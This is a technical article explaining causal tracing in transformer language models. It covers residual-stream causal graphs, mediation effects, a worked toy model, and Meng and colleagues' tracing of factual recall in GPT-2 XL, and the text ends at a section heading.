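# Causal tracing in language models, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes of a causal graph

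## How a transformer is drawn as a causal graph

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model cause it to give a particular answer. A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every word or word piece that might come next. After "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model that has learned the fact gives "Seattle" a high probability. Observing the network is not enough to find the components that produce this answer, because a component's activity can vary with the answer without contributing to it. Researchers therefore run the model, overwrite an internal value, let the remaining computation proceed, and measure how much the output changes.

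Causal tracing is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, and it takes its concepts from the statistical study of cause and effect. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it under this name in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added noise to the subject of a factual sentence, then restored the model's internal states one place at a time.

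Readers of these experiments can easily confuse three claims: that a component carries a fact on a given prompt, that the model needs the component to answer, and that the component stores the fact in its weights, the numbers set by training. In a trace, researchers overwrite activations, which are the values the network computes afresh for each prompt. A trace therefore gives fairly direct evidence about the first two claims, but the claim about storage needs further argument. All three claims presuppose a causal graph of the model, and that graph depends on some details of how the model works.

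### Tokens, heads and MLP blocks

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a name like "Space Needle" takes up two or more of them. The model begins with a vector for each token, the embedding, which in GPT models also includes a term for the token's position. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. Meng and colleagues write the work of one layer, at one position, as

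h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and m(l) is the contribution of its MLP block. Each layer only adds; nothing in the equation overwrites h(l − 1). For a model of L layers the last hidden state is therefore

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

and the model computes its next-token probabilities from this sum at the last token of the prompt. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers exchange information by adding to it and taking projections of it.

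An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. Three learned matrices turn the hidden state at each position into a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at every position up to and including the current one, then normalises the scores into weights that add up to one. These weights determine how much the head copies from each position. The head uses them to average the value vectors, which carry the information being copied, then multiplies the average by a fourth learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

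Textbooks describe an attention layer as concatenating the results of all its heads and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products. The graph depends on this equivalence because it lets a researcher change what one head contributes while leaving the contributions of the other heads in the layer unchanged.

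The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is simpler. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (called neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. In GPT-2, its input is the residual stream after the heads in the same layer have added to it. The block works on one token position at a time, so only heads move information between positions. In the Space Needle sentence, information from the subject's tokens can reach the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "Seattle", only through attention.

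### Nodes and edges

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes in a graph that runs from the input to the scores for the next token. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. Adding one node for the embedding and one for the output brings the graph to 158 nodes.

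An edge runs from one node to another if the output of the first enters the input of the second without passing through a third. Every node has an edge to every later node, because the residual stream makes each component's input a sum that includes the output of every earlier component as a separate term. A component in layer 2 therefore has a direct edge to a head in layer 9, whereas in a plain chain it could influence layer 9 only through layers 3 to 8. Heads in the same layer have no edges between them because they run in parallel.

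GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and an MLP block. A head in the first layer has one possible source, the embedding. A head in the second layer has 14, since the first layer adds 13 components, and each further layer adds another 13. The number of sources per head, summed over the twelve layers, is 870, so with twelve heads per layer there are 10,440 connections into heads. Most researchers count queries, keys and values as three separate inputs to a head, which gives 31,320 edges. An MLP block has the same sources as the heads in its layer, plus those twelve heads, which adds 1,014 edges across all layers. The output node has 157 incoming edges, one from the embedding and one from each component. The total is 32,491, the figure that Hanna and colleagues give for GPT-2 small and that *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) repeats alongside the count of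 158 nodes.

Tripling the edges into heads is useful because an earlier head can affect a later one in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues distinguish: through its queries, its keys or its values. A change to the values alters what the later head copies, while a change to the queries or keys alters where it copies from. Their best-known case is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the text "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", after which GPT-2 predicts "athan" with much more confidence than after a lone "N". In the minimal version of the mechanism, a head in an early layer marks each position with the token that precedes it, and this mark enters the keys of the induction head. When the current token is "N", the induction head attends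 to the position marked "preceded by N" and copies the token there. A single edge between the two heads would show that they interact, but not that the earlier head affects where the later one attends.

Most of the 32,491 edges show only possible influence. A head works with a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads whose parts do not overlap have almost no influence on each other, even though an edge connects them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses a graph of only the 144 heads of GPT-2, in which 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate edges, fewer than 4 per cent, pass a statistical test. The median distance between the two heads is five layers for the edges that pass, compared with four for all eligible pairs. Drawing the model as a chain, with each layer connected mainly to the next, would therefore leave out most of the edges that pass.

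The terms in the sum are not strictly independent, because the model applies layer normalisation before each head and MLP block, and again before the output. Layer normalisation rescales the whole vector by an amount that depends on the complete sum, so changing one term slightly changes the size of all the others. Elhage and colleagues absorb the operation into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", which is convenient and harmless for many purposes but does not remove this dependence.

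### A causal graph with known mechanisms

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this field, treats a network's computation graph as the full causal graph of its behaviour. The underlying notion of cause is counterfactual, meaning that one event causally depends on another if it would not have occurred without the other. In medicine or economics, a causal graph is a hypothesis. Its arrows may be wrong, unmeasured variables may distort the result, and no one can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

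The arrows in a trained transformer's causal graph follow from its architecture, the function at each node is available as code and weights, and the same prompt yields the same probabilities each time. A researcher can therefore run one prompt under any number of interventions and compare the outcomes directly. Much of the causal literature concerns when an effect can be inferred from incomplete data, a problem that does not arise for a neural network. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) rightly emphasize this advantage in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

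The complete causal graph of a transformer is known and is in a sense already a full explanation of the model, but it is far too large to understand. Researchers therefore have to choose coarser or fewer nodes, and the model does not determine which. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that one can draw the same computation at different levels of detail by merging or splitting nodes. One graph of GPT-2 small, for example, has 32,491 edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component a separate node at every token position, and its graph of the same model averages about 593,000 edges on one set of prompts. For Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, the figure is close to 26 million.

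Mueller and colleagues compare the units that could serve as nodes. Whole layers are few and quick to test, but each does so many things that finding it important explains little. Single neurons are the finest units built into the network, and many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, often match human concepts better, but their weights are not part of the original graph. The researcher has to learn them with an additional tool, which may introduce errors. Heads and MLP blocks fall between layers and neurons in size. They are few enough to search exhaustively, and heads also carry information between tokens. The outputs of both are still vectors of many dimensions, so a head that is important for one behaviour usually has other functions too.

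### Total, direct and indirect effects

The effects that researchers measure on this graph go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), first presented in 2001, uses an old example of a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. The pill's total effect on thrombosis therefore combines a harmful direct effect with a protective indirect effect through pregnancy, the mediator.

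For a language model, taking or not taking the pill corresponds to a pair of runs. The clean run uses the original prompt. The corrupted run uses a version with the relevant information removed or changed, for example with another landmark in place of the Space Needle. The outcome is a number computed from the output, such as the probability of "Seattle" or the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for a chosen wrong one.

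Let y(A, B) stand for the outcome when the prompt is A and the mediator takes the value that it has under prompt B. In an ordinary run A and B are the same. With the corrupted prompt as the starting point, the definitions are:

- **Total effect:** y(clean, clean) − y(corrupted, corrupted). The whole input changes.
- **Indirect effect:** y(corrupted, clean) − y(corrupted, corrupted). The prompt stays corrupted, and the mediator alone takes its clean value.
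- **Direct effect:** y(clean, corrupted) − y(corrupted, corrupted). The prompt changes, and the mediator stays where it was.

Pearl calls the last two effects "natural" because the mediator takes the value it would have had under one of the two inputs. A "controlled" direct effect instead fixes the mediator at a level the experimenter picks. Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because they can require knowing, for example, how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. In a transformer, the experimenter can get the mediator's value under the other input by running that prompt and saving the value.

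A path-specific effect is the part of the total effect that travels along a chosen set of edges. Pearl defines it through a modified model in which every node computes its value from the new values of its inputs along the chosen edges and from the old values along all others. In statistics, such effects often cannot be estimated. Pearl gives an example with only four variables in which no amount of observational data is enough, even without hidden common causes. In a transformer, the modified model is easy to compute because the input to each node is a sum. Hanna and colleagues write this input as the sum, over the node's incoming edges, of i·z + (1 − i)·z′, where z is the source's output in the current run, z′ is its output in the corrupted run, and i is 1 for the chosen edges and 0 for the rest. Path patching applies this idea in experiments by replacing a node's value along some of its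 outgoing paths and holding the others fixed.

Activation patching is the cruder operation on nodes. It replaces a node's entire output in one run with its output from another. Restoring puts a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether the node is enough to bring the answer back. Removing, also called ablation or knockout, puts a corrupted, average or zero value into the clean run to test whether the answer depends on the node. In the notation above, the gain from restoring is y(corrupted, clean) − y(corrupted, corrupted), which is the indirect effect. The loss from removing is y(clean, clean) − y(clean, corrupted), which is instead the total effect minus the direct effect. The literature is inconsistent about which of these it calls the indirect effect. Meng and colleagues define it by restoring, while the formula in the survey by Mueller and colleagues overwrites the mediator in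 a normal run, which amounts to removing whenever the normal run is the clean one.

### A toy model

A model with three components can show the difference. The input is a single number x, which is also the embedding. A head computes h = 2x, where h now denotes the head's output instead of a hidden state. An MLP block computes m = max(0, x + h − 3), which is zero unless x + h exceeds 3. The model's output is the sum y = x + h + m, as in a residual stream. The clean input is x = 2 and the corrupted input is x = 0.

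| Run | x and h entering m | m | x and h entering y | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2, 4 | 3 | 2, 4 | 9 |
| Corrupted | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, h restored | 0, 4 | 1 | 0, 4 | 5 |
| Clean, h removed | 2, 0 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| Corrupted, edge x to m restored | 2, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, edge h to m restored | 0, 4 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, both edges into m restored | 2, 4 | 3 | 0, 0 | 3 |

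The total effect is 9. Restoring h in the corrupted run raises the output by 5, of which 4 comes directly from h and 1 passes through m. Removing h from the clean run lowers the output by 7, of which 4 is direct and 3 passes through m. The two experiments give different results for the same head and the same pair of inputs because the MLP block has a threshold of 3. In the clean run, x and h together lift the block's input well above this threshold. With h alone the input is barely above it, and with x alone it is below.

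A theorem by Pearl explains the gap. The total effect of a change always equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the direct effect is 2, the output of the clean run with h removed. The reverse change, from clean to corrupted, has an indirect effect of −7 through h, so the total effect is 2 − (−7) = 9. The sum of the direct and indirect effects of the original change does not equal the total effect in general, and here it is 2 + 5 = 7. The missing 2 is the part of the output that exists only when x and h reach the MLP block together. In a linear model the two formulas agree, because a change and its reverse have equal effects of opposite sign.

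The last three rows show where it occurs. Restoring the edge from x to m gives m = 0, and restoring the edge from h to m gives m = 1, but restoring both gives m = 3. Someone who tested edges by restoring them one at a time would therefore discard the edge from x to m, even though removing it from the clean run lowers m from 3 to 1 and the output by 2. Edges and nodes that act together, as in a logical "and", seem to have weak effects when restored and strong effects when removed. The reverse holds when either of two components would be enough, because restoring one has a strong effect but removing one has little. How often real models behave in either way is an empirical question.

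Written as paths, the toy model has four routes from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make such routes explicit by giving each its own copy of the input, which here leads to

y = x₀ + 2x₁ + max(0, x₂ + 2x₃ − 3)

Setting one copy at a time to its clean value of 2, and the others to 0, gives path-specific effects of 2, 4, 0 and 1. They add up to 7, which is short of the total by the same interaction. In the formula, any intervention on h changes x₁ and x₃ together, and only a path can separate them, which is why Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call paths strictly more expressive than nodes. The drawback of paths is that there are so many. In each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, a path from embedding to output can pass through any one of twelve heads or none, and then through or around the MLP block. That makes 26 to the twelfth power, or roughly 95 million billion paths, even without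 distinguishing queries, keys and values.

The replacement value also affects the result of an experiment on the toy model. Setting h to its corrupted value of 0 lowers the output by 7, while setting it to its average over the two inputs, which is 2, lowers the output by only 4, from 9 to 5. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that replacing outputs with zero in GPT-2 small gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value as a constant, and they used averages over similar sentences instead. Replacing an output with such an average removes only the information that varies between those sentences, so the choice of sentences determines what the experiment removes.

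The other choice concerns the word "direct". If m is a node of the graph, the direct effect of h on the output when restored is 4. If the researcher leaves m out and lets it count as part of the wiring, the direct effect is 5. This is no mere curiosity of the toy, for Wang and colleagues draw their graph of heads in just that way: a path from one head to another remains direct for them even if it runs through MLP blocks. (Both figures concern a component's effect on the output. Pearl's direct effect is that of the input, along every route that avoids the mediator, and for h it was 2.)

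All of these interventions can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal operation, and an MLP block's response to that state need not reveal what it does otherwise. In the toy model, h is always twice x, so no input produces the combination of x = 0 and h = 4 that restoring creates. In a transformer, the mismatch can be mild or severe. Hanna and colleagues cite a warning that replacing a node's output with zeros may take it so far outside its normal range that the model breaks even if the node is unimportant. Using values from a closely matched prompt reduces this risk but does not remove it.

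### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in a study of gender bias, and Mueller and colleagues credit them with popularising causal methods in the field. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 tends to continue with "she". The outcome they measured was the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. For this prompt, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised "he" to 31.5 per cent and lowered "she" to 2.4 per cent, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

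To find which components mediate the change, they kept the sentence about the nurse but gave one component the value it had taken in the sentence about the man. The resulting change in the output is the indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word and held the component at its old value. Each sentence serves as the other's counterfactual, so neither has to be corrupted.

They tested neurons and attention heads as mediators. For neurons, they used 2,873 prompts built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, and intervened on the hidden state at the profession word. They call each number in that hidden state, at any layer, a "neuron". For heads, they used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming" while swapping "she" for "he". They replaced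 the head's attention weights, which determine where it copies from, but still computed its values from the actual prompt. In the graph, this intervenes on the head's queries and keys, not its full output. On the profession prompts, the average total effect was 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy of the network with random weights, so the effect comes from training.

Vig and colleagues' first finding was that the effects are sparse. Ten of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, chosen one after another for the largest gain, matched the effect of intervening on all 144, and the first six of them came from layers 4 and 5. About 4 per cent of the neurons matched the effect of all neurons, and more than half of these were in the embedding and the first layer. Vig and colleagues also report that many of the remaining 134 heads reduce the effect, so the total for all 144 combines contributions in both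 directions, and ten heads can match it even though the others also have effects.

The second finding was that heads and neurons combine differently. When Vig and colleagues added up the indirect effects of single heads, the sum differed from the effect of a joint intervention by between 0.7 and 11.3 per cent, depending on the model, so heads seemed to work largely independently. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0 while the joint effect was 112.3, a difference they call synergy. Part of this gap may come from the scale. A hundred neurons that each raise a ratio by 4 per cent have separate effects that sum to 4, but together they multiply the ratio by about 50 if their effects simply multiply. They report that their results held up under other measures, including differences between probabilities, which is evidence against the scale explaining the whole gap.

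The third finding was that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, both for the most important heads individually and for all heads together. For all neurons together, the sum is correct by construction, since replacing every neuron at the profession word has the same effect as replacing the word. For heads, the result surprised the researchers because nothing guarantees it in a nonlinear model. They worked out that it holds when removing the mediator's contribution from the changed run lowers the effect by as much as adding it to the original run raises it. Those two amounts were 7 and 5 in the toy model, but nearly equal in GPT-2 small for the leading heads on the pronoun sentences. However, the total effect on those sentences was only about 0.25, and almost any smooth function is close to additive over such a small change. The result is therefore weak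 evidence that effects can be added when a corruption changes the output a lot, as adding noise to the subject of a factual sentence does.

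## Tracing a thousand facts through GPT-2 XL

Adding noise to a subject is a much harsher change than replacing "nurse" with "man". Meng and colleagues chose it to get a baseline in which the model can no longer use the subject. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They treat each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the prompt gives the subject (the Space Needle) and the relation (being in the centre of some city), and the model must predict the object, "Seattle".

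### Three runs of one sentence

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researcher saves every hidden state along with the contribution of every attention layer and MLP block. The corrupted run uses the same prompt, but before the first layer the researcher adds noise to the embedding of each subject token:

h*(0) = h(0) + ε

Here h*(0) is the corrupted embedding, and each component of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings over a body of text. All other tokens keep their embeddings. The noise has nine times the variance of the token embeddings, so it accounts for about nine tenths of the variance in a corrupted embedding.

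In the restoration run, the researcher corrupts the subject again, replaces one hidden state at one token position with its clean value, and runs the later layers from there. The indirect effect of that state is the increase in the probability of "Seattle" over the corrupted run.

*Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023), a public code notebook, reproduces the trace of this sentence and prints the probabilities with and without noise. GPT-2 splits the subject into the four tokens "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", so "le" is the last subject token. In the clean run, "Seattle" has a probability of 97.6 per cent, and the runner-up, the beginning of "Bellevue", has 0.3 per cent. With one sample of noise on the four tokens, "Seattle" drops to 2.6 per cent and ranks third, behind "Los" and "San" and just ahead of "Toronto", "Chicago" and "Houston".

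These are all cities or the beginnings of city names, as expected, because the noise covers only the building's name and "is in downtown" still indicates that a city should follow. A component that only uses the relation to narrow the answer down to cities can still do so in the corrupted run, so restoring it gains little, even if the model relies on it heavily. This kind of trace therefore finds the components that handle the subject.

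The full trace repeats the restoration run for every layer and position. With 48 layers and seven tokens, that makes 336 runs for the hidden states, and Arora does the same for MLP blocks and attention. The architecture determines some results in advance. Restoring the final hidden state at the last token returns exactly the clean probabilities, because the model computes its output from that state. Restoring the final hidden state at any other position has no effect, because no layer remains to carry it to the last token. Restoring the embeddings of "is", "in" and "downtown" also has no effect, because those embeddings contain no noise.

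Information about the subject must therefore travel from the four noisy positions at the bottom of the network to the last position at the top, but the architecture does not determine where it crosses. Meng and colleagues found that the states with large restoring effects were concentrated in two areas. If the information had crossed gradually, at many tokens and in many layers, no single state between the two ends would have restored much. The "late site" lies in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, and they call it unsurprising because the information must end up there. They present the "early site", in the middle layers at the last subject token, as a new discovery.

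### Averages over known facts

One sentence could be a special case, so they repeated the procedure on 1,000 prompts. They took facts and sentence templates from CounterFact, a dataset they had built for testing edits to a model's knowledge, and let GPT-2 XL continue each text with its most probable token at every step. They kept a text if the model named the correct object before any other capitalised word, and cut it off just before the object. The model's most probable next token is therefore correct for every prompt. Its probability still averages only 27.0 per cent, because the rest is spread over many other continuations.

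With noise on the subject, averaged over ten samples per prompt, this probability falls to 8.47 per cent, so the average total effect is 18.6 percentage points. The remaining probability likely comes from the relation and the wording alone.

The Space Needle fact is far from typical of this sample, because its probability falls by 95 points in Arora's run. Averages of raw probabilities give such confident facts much more weight, since a fact the model gives a probability of 10 per cent can add at most ten points to any effect. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same procedure to models that fill in masked tokens. It reports the fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that a restoration recovers, which avoids a similar problem when comparing models. Meng and colleagues report points, so the last column below converts their averages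 into shares of the average total effect.

| Restored in the corrupted run | Place | Gain in points | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten MLP blocks | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention layers | Last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention layers | Last token of the prompt, centred on layer 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

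Restoring a single hidden state out of several hundred thus recovers nearly half of what the noise removed. The MLP blocks restore about four times as much as attention does at the last subject token, but attention matters more at the last token of the prompt. The 95 per cent confidence intervals support the difference between the peak and its surroundings at both tokens.

The 8.7 points come from the main text of the paper, and the appendix disagrees. There, Meng and colleagues write that restoring the layer-15 state raises the average score to 15.0 per cent, a gain of only 6.5 points over 8.47. A gain of 8.7 points requires a score of about 17.2 per cent. The appendix gives the same 15.0 per cent for the MLP window centred on layer 17, where it agrees with the 6.6 points in the main text up to rounding. The figure for the hidden state is therefore probably a slip, and the main text is the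 safer source. (The 8.0 points for attention at the last token follow from the appendix, which gives a restored score of 16.5 per cent.)

The shares in the table should not be added together, because the early and late sites lie on the same route. The information that attention delivers to the last token around layer 32 may be the same information that the last subject token held in layer 15. If so, restoring it at either site brings back the same part of the answer.

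An average at a fixed place also hides how much a restoration can do for an individual fact. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective layer for each fact separately, restoring one hidden state at the last subject token raised the score to 19.5 per cent on average. Restoring the most effective run of ten MLP blocks raised it to 23.6 per cent, close to the clean 27.0. That is much higher than the 15.0 per cent at the best fixed place, so the most effective place must vary from fact to fact. Part of the difference comes from the selection itself, because the highest of several hundred noisy values tends to exceed the value at any place chosen beforehand.

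### Windows of ten layers

The hidden-state result and the results for MLP blocks and attention come from interventions of very different sizes. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of just one MLP block or attention layer, the effect was generally negligible. They therefore restored a tracing window of ten adjacent layers, from four below the plotted layer to five above it, with fewer at the two ends of the network. The MLP peak at layer 17, counting from 0, comes from restoring the MLP outputs of blocks 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model's layers.

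Restoring one hidden state can have an effect that restoring one MLP output cannot, because the residual stream is a sum. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15 removes the noise at that position and replaces everything the layers up to that point have added. Restoring one MLP output corrects a single term and leaves the noise and all the other corrupted terms in the sum. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also uses windows, and gives the small size of each layer's contribution as the reason.

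Meng and colleagues take the weak single-layer effects as a sign that the decisive information accumulates across layers. If ten blocks contributed equally and their effects simply added up, each would account for about 0.66 points, which is small enough to seem negligible. The weak effects would also fit a mechanism like the one in the toy model, where later components respond fully only when several contributions are present together. A ten-layer trace cannot distinguish between these explanations without figures for the single layers.

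Windows also blur the location of the effect. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, so a single influential block would raise the whole curve over ten layers. The peak shows that some of the blocks from 13 to 22 are jointly effective when restored, but not which of them matter most. The blocks inside a window do not respond to one another, since each output is fixed at its clean value. Any gain from restoring the window must pass through attention, which can read the restored position, or through MLP blocks above the window.

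The attention results lose further detail because each node is a whole attention layer, the sum of all its heads, and a window combines ten layers. Restoring attention in layers 28 to 37 at the last token of the prompt can recover part of the correct answer's probability, but this does not show which heads are responsible or how many. Some heads in the window may even counteract the others, as Vig and colleagues found for gender bias.

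### Freezing the MLP outputs

A restored hidden state can have a strong effect either because it already contains the answer in a form that attention can copy, or because it only identifies the subject clearly enough for later layers to find the answer. To separate these cases, Meng and colleagues changed the graph. They first saved the outputs of all the MLP blocks at one subject token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state at that token, as before, but fixed each MLP block above that state to its saved, corrupted output, whatever its input was.

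If the restored state is in layer l, the hidden state in a higher layer k at the same position is

- **in the ordinary trace:** h(k) = h(l) + the sum of a(j) + m(j) over all layers j from l + 1 to k
- **in the severed graph:** h(k) = h(l) + the sum of a(j) + m*(j) over the same layers

where h(l) is the clean value and m*(j) is the saved output. The attention contributions a(j) are free to change in both. In the severed graph, the restored state can therefore influence the answer only along paths that avoid the MLP blocks at this position, which makes the result a path-specific effect in Pearl's sense. MLP blocks at other positions, including the last token of the prompt, work normally. The toy model gives a small example: restoring the head raised the output from 0 to 5, but if the MLP block stays frozen at its corrupted value of 0, the output rises only to 4. The gap of 1 is the part of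 the effect that needs the block.

In GPT-2 XL, the gap at the last subject token depends strongly on the layer. Hidden states in the lowest layers lose their effect when the MLP blocks above them are frozen, while those in higher layers keep most of it. When Meng and colleagues froze the attention layers at this token instead, no similar gap appeared. They conclude that MLP computation in the middle layers is essential for recalling a fact. On this reading, a low-layer state holds the subject's name, and the MLP blocks above it turn the name into a representation from which the model can derive the answer, finishing before the upper layers.

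The shape of the gap depends partly on how many MLP blocks lie above the restored state. That number falls as the restored state moves up, so the gap has to close towards the top in any model. The attention experiment is a good control for this, because the number of frozen attention layers falls in the same way, yet no such gap appears at the bottom.

It is a weaker control for interference. A frozen MLP output is the one the block computed for a garbled name, so adding it to a clean hidden state may interfere with the layers above. Some of the lost effect could then come from this interference rather than from the absence of a contribution that the answer needs, and corrupted MLP outputs might interfere more than corrupted attention outputs do. Freezing the blocks at an average value would help separate the two causes, though any fixed value is somewhat artificial.

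Later work has reused the severed graph. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) describes a method for changing many facts in a model at once, and selects the layers to edit by finding where freezing the MLP blocks opens the largest gap between the ordinary and severed traces. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the paper's ordinary trace shows a strong effect of attention in the earliest layers at the last subject token. The severed trace suggests that attention there is not an important mediator of recall, although the ordinary trace alone would have made it a plausible place for the fact. Both results can hold because early attention can collect the pieces of a name such as "Space Needle" at its last token, and once a restored hidden state includes them, attention at that position has little left to add.

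*Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) applies the test to relations. Freezing the MLP blocks again reduces the effect in the early and middle layers, but freezing attention also makes a clear difference, at around layers 10 to 20. This makes the control more credible, since the procedure can evidently detect a contribution from attention when there is one.

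Causal tracing does not require attention. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba, which moves information between tokens by other means, and patches corrupted values into one kind of internal path at a time. Averaged over 400 examples, the traces separate the roles of the early-to-middle and later layers more sharply than they do in transformers.

### Subjects whose last token matters little

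The averages support the last subject token as the usual decisive site, but Meng and colleagues publish several exceptions. When the model recalls that Microsoft developed the file system NTFS, the MLP blocks at the final letter of the name are decisive, as expected. In a very similar sentence about Windows Media Player, however, the decisive token is "Windows", and the words after it matter little. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, "Mitsubishi" is decisive and "Electric" is not. These exceptions are unsurprising because the first word of each name is enough to determine the answer, and the model can presumably process it before the rest of the name arrives.

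The trace for Madame de Montesson's place of death is more troubling because it points to the word "Madame". A French title makes a French place of death likely, so a model could predict one without having learned anything about this woman. In another trace, about a musician's instrument, no run of MLP blocks at the tokens of the name is decisive, and the answer "piano" seems to depend on the word "performing" in the prompt.

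The selection of prompts cannot exclude such guesses, because it counts a fact as known whenever the model produces the right object. The noise baseline removes guesses that rest on the relation alone, since the model can still make them in the corrupted run, but not guesses based on part of the name, because the noise corrupts both "Madame" and "Montesson". Some of the 18.6 points may therefore reflect associations with a title, a nationality or a brand, and the averages do not show how much.

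The split between MLP and attention effects is also less regular in single traces. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many traces of individual facts do not divide cleanly into an early MLP site and a late attention site. Some show MLP effects at both sites, and even where the modules do separate, the MLP blocks can still have a weaker but visible effect at the late site. An average over 1,000 facts can show two separate sites even if many individual traces do not.

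### The localized factual association hypothesis

From these traces, Meng and colleagues propose a mechanism that they call the localized factual association hypothesis. An MLP block in the middle layers receives an input that encodes a subject and produces an output that recalls properties the model has memorised about it. The outputs of several such blocks accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt. The hypothesis places a factual association

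1. in the MLP blocks,
2. at specific middle layers,
3. at the moment when the model processes the last token of the subject.

The trace supports each of these to a different degree. Both the window experiment (6.6 points for MLP blocks against 1.6 for attention) and the severed graph support the role of the MLP blocks. The severed graph is the better evidence because it tests whether the effect of a restored state depends on the blocks above it. The trace locates the effect in the middle layers only to within the width of the window. The last subject token is the best place on average, with exceptions such as Mitsubishi Electric.

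These results show that, on particular prompts, restoring certain clean activations is enough to recover part of an answer that noise on the subject has destroyed. Descriptions of the method can easily claim more than this. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) first describes causal tracing as a way to identify where a network stores facts, then says, more accurately, that it helps find which parts of a representation are sufficient to retrieve the correct output.

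Sufficiency also doesn't show that the model needs these components, which only removing them would test. The direct effect, together with the total effect, would have given the loss from removing the mediator, but Meng and colleagues report in a footnote that they found it "noisy and uninformative". The severed graph comes closer to a removal, but it too starts from a corrupted subject. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* separately knocks out MLP blocks in its own models, and the result points to the same early-to-middle layers as its trace.

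Inferring where the fact is stored is a larger step still. The paper's hypothesis places the association in the MLP modules, but on their project page Meng and colleagues specify the "MLP module parameters", which are weights. The weights are identical in all three runs of a trace, so the experiment doesn't test whether changing them would change the fact the model recalls.

In one hypothetical model, the weights of the middle MLP blocks turn a representation of the Space Needle into one of Seattle. In another, the embeddings and the lowest layers already associate the name with Seattle, and the middle blocks only convert this information into a form that higher attention heads can read. In either model, restoring the clean outputs of the middle blocks could bring back the answer, and freezing those blocks at their corrupted values would block the effect of a low-layer state. The results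 from the trace and the severed graph are therefore consistent with both models, although only the first stores the fact in the middle MLP weights, as hypothesized.

Meng and colleagues had reasons beyond the trace for preferring the first model. Earlier research had described MLP layers as memories in which one matrix detects a pattern and the next outputs the associated content, and Elhage and colleagues had described attention as moving information between positions. The hypothesis combines these two ideas with the locations found by tracing. The combination is plausible, but the claim about memory comes largely from the earlier work.

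They also propose that the order of the middle layers has no special importance, so that any middle MLP block could store any fact equally well. They draw on an experiment in which exchanging layers of a transformer changed its behaviour very little. The proposal concerns where a fact could be stored, so the model may still have spread the fact over many layers during training, as the negligible effects of single blocks would suggest. To test the proposal, they inserted a new fact by changing the weights of one middle MLP block, whereas the trace had left the weights fixed.

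## Repeating the trace with other corruptions, prompts and models

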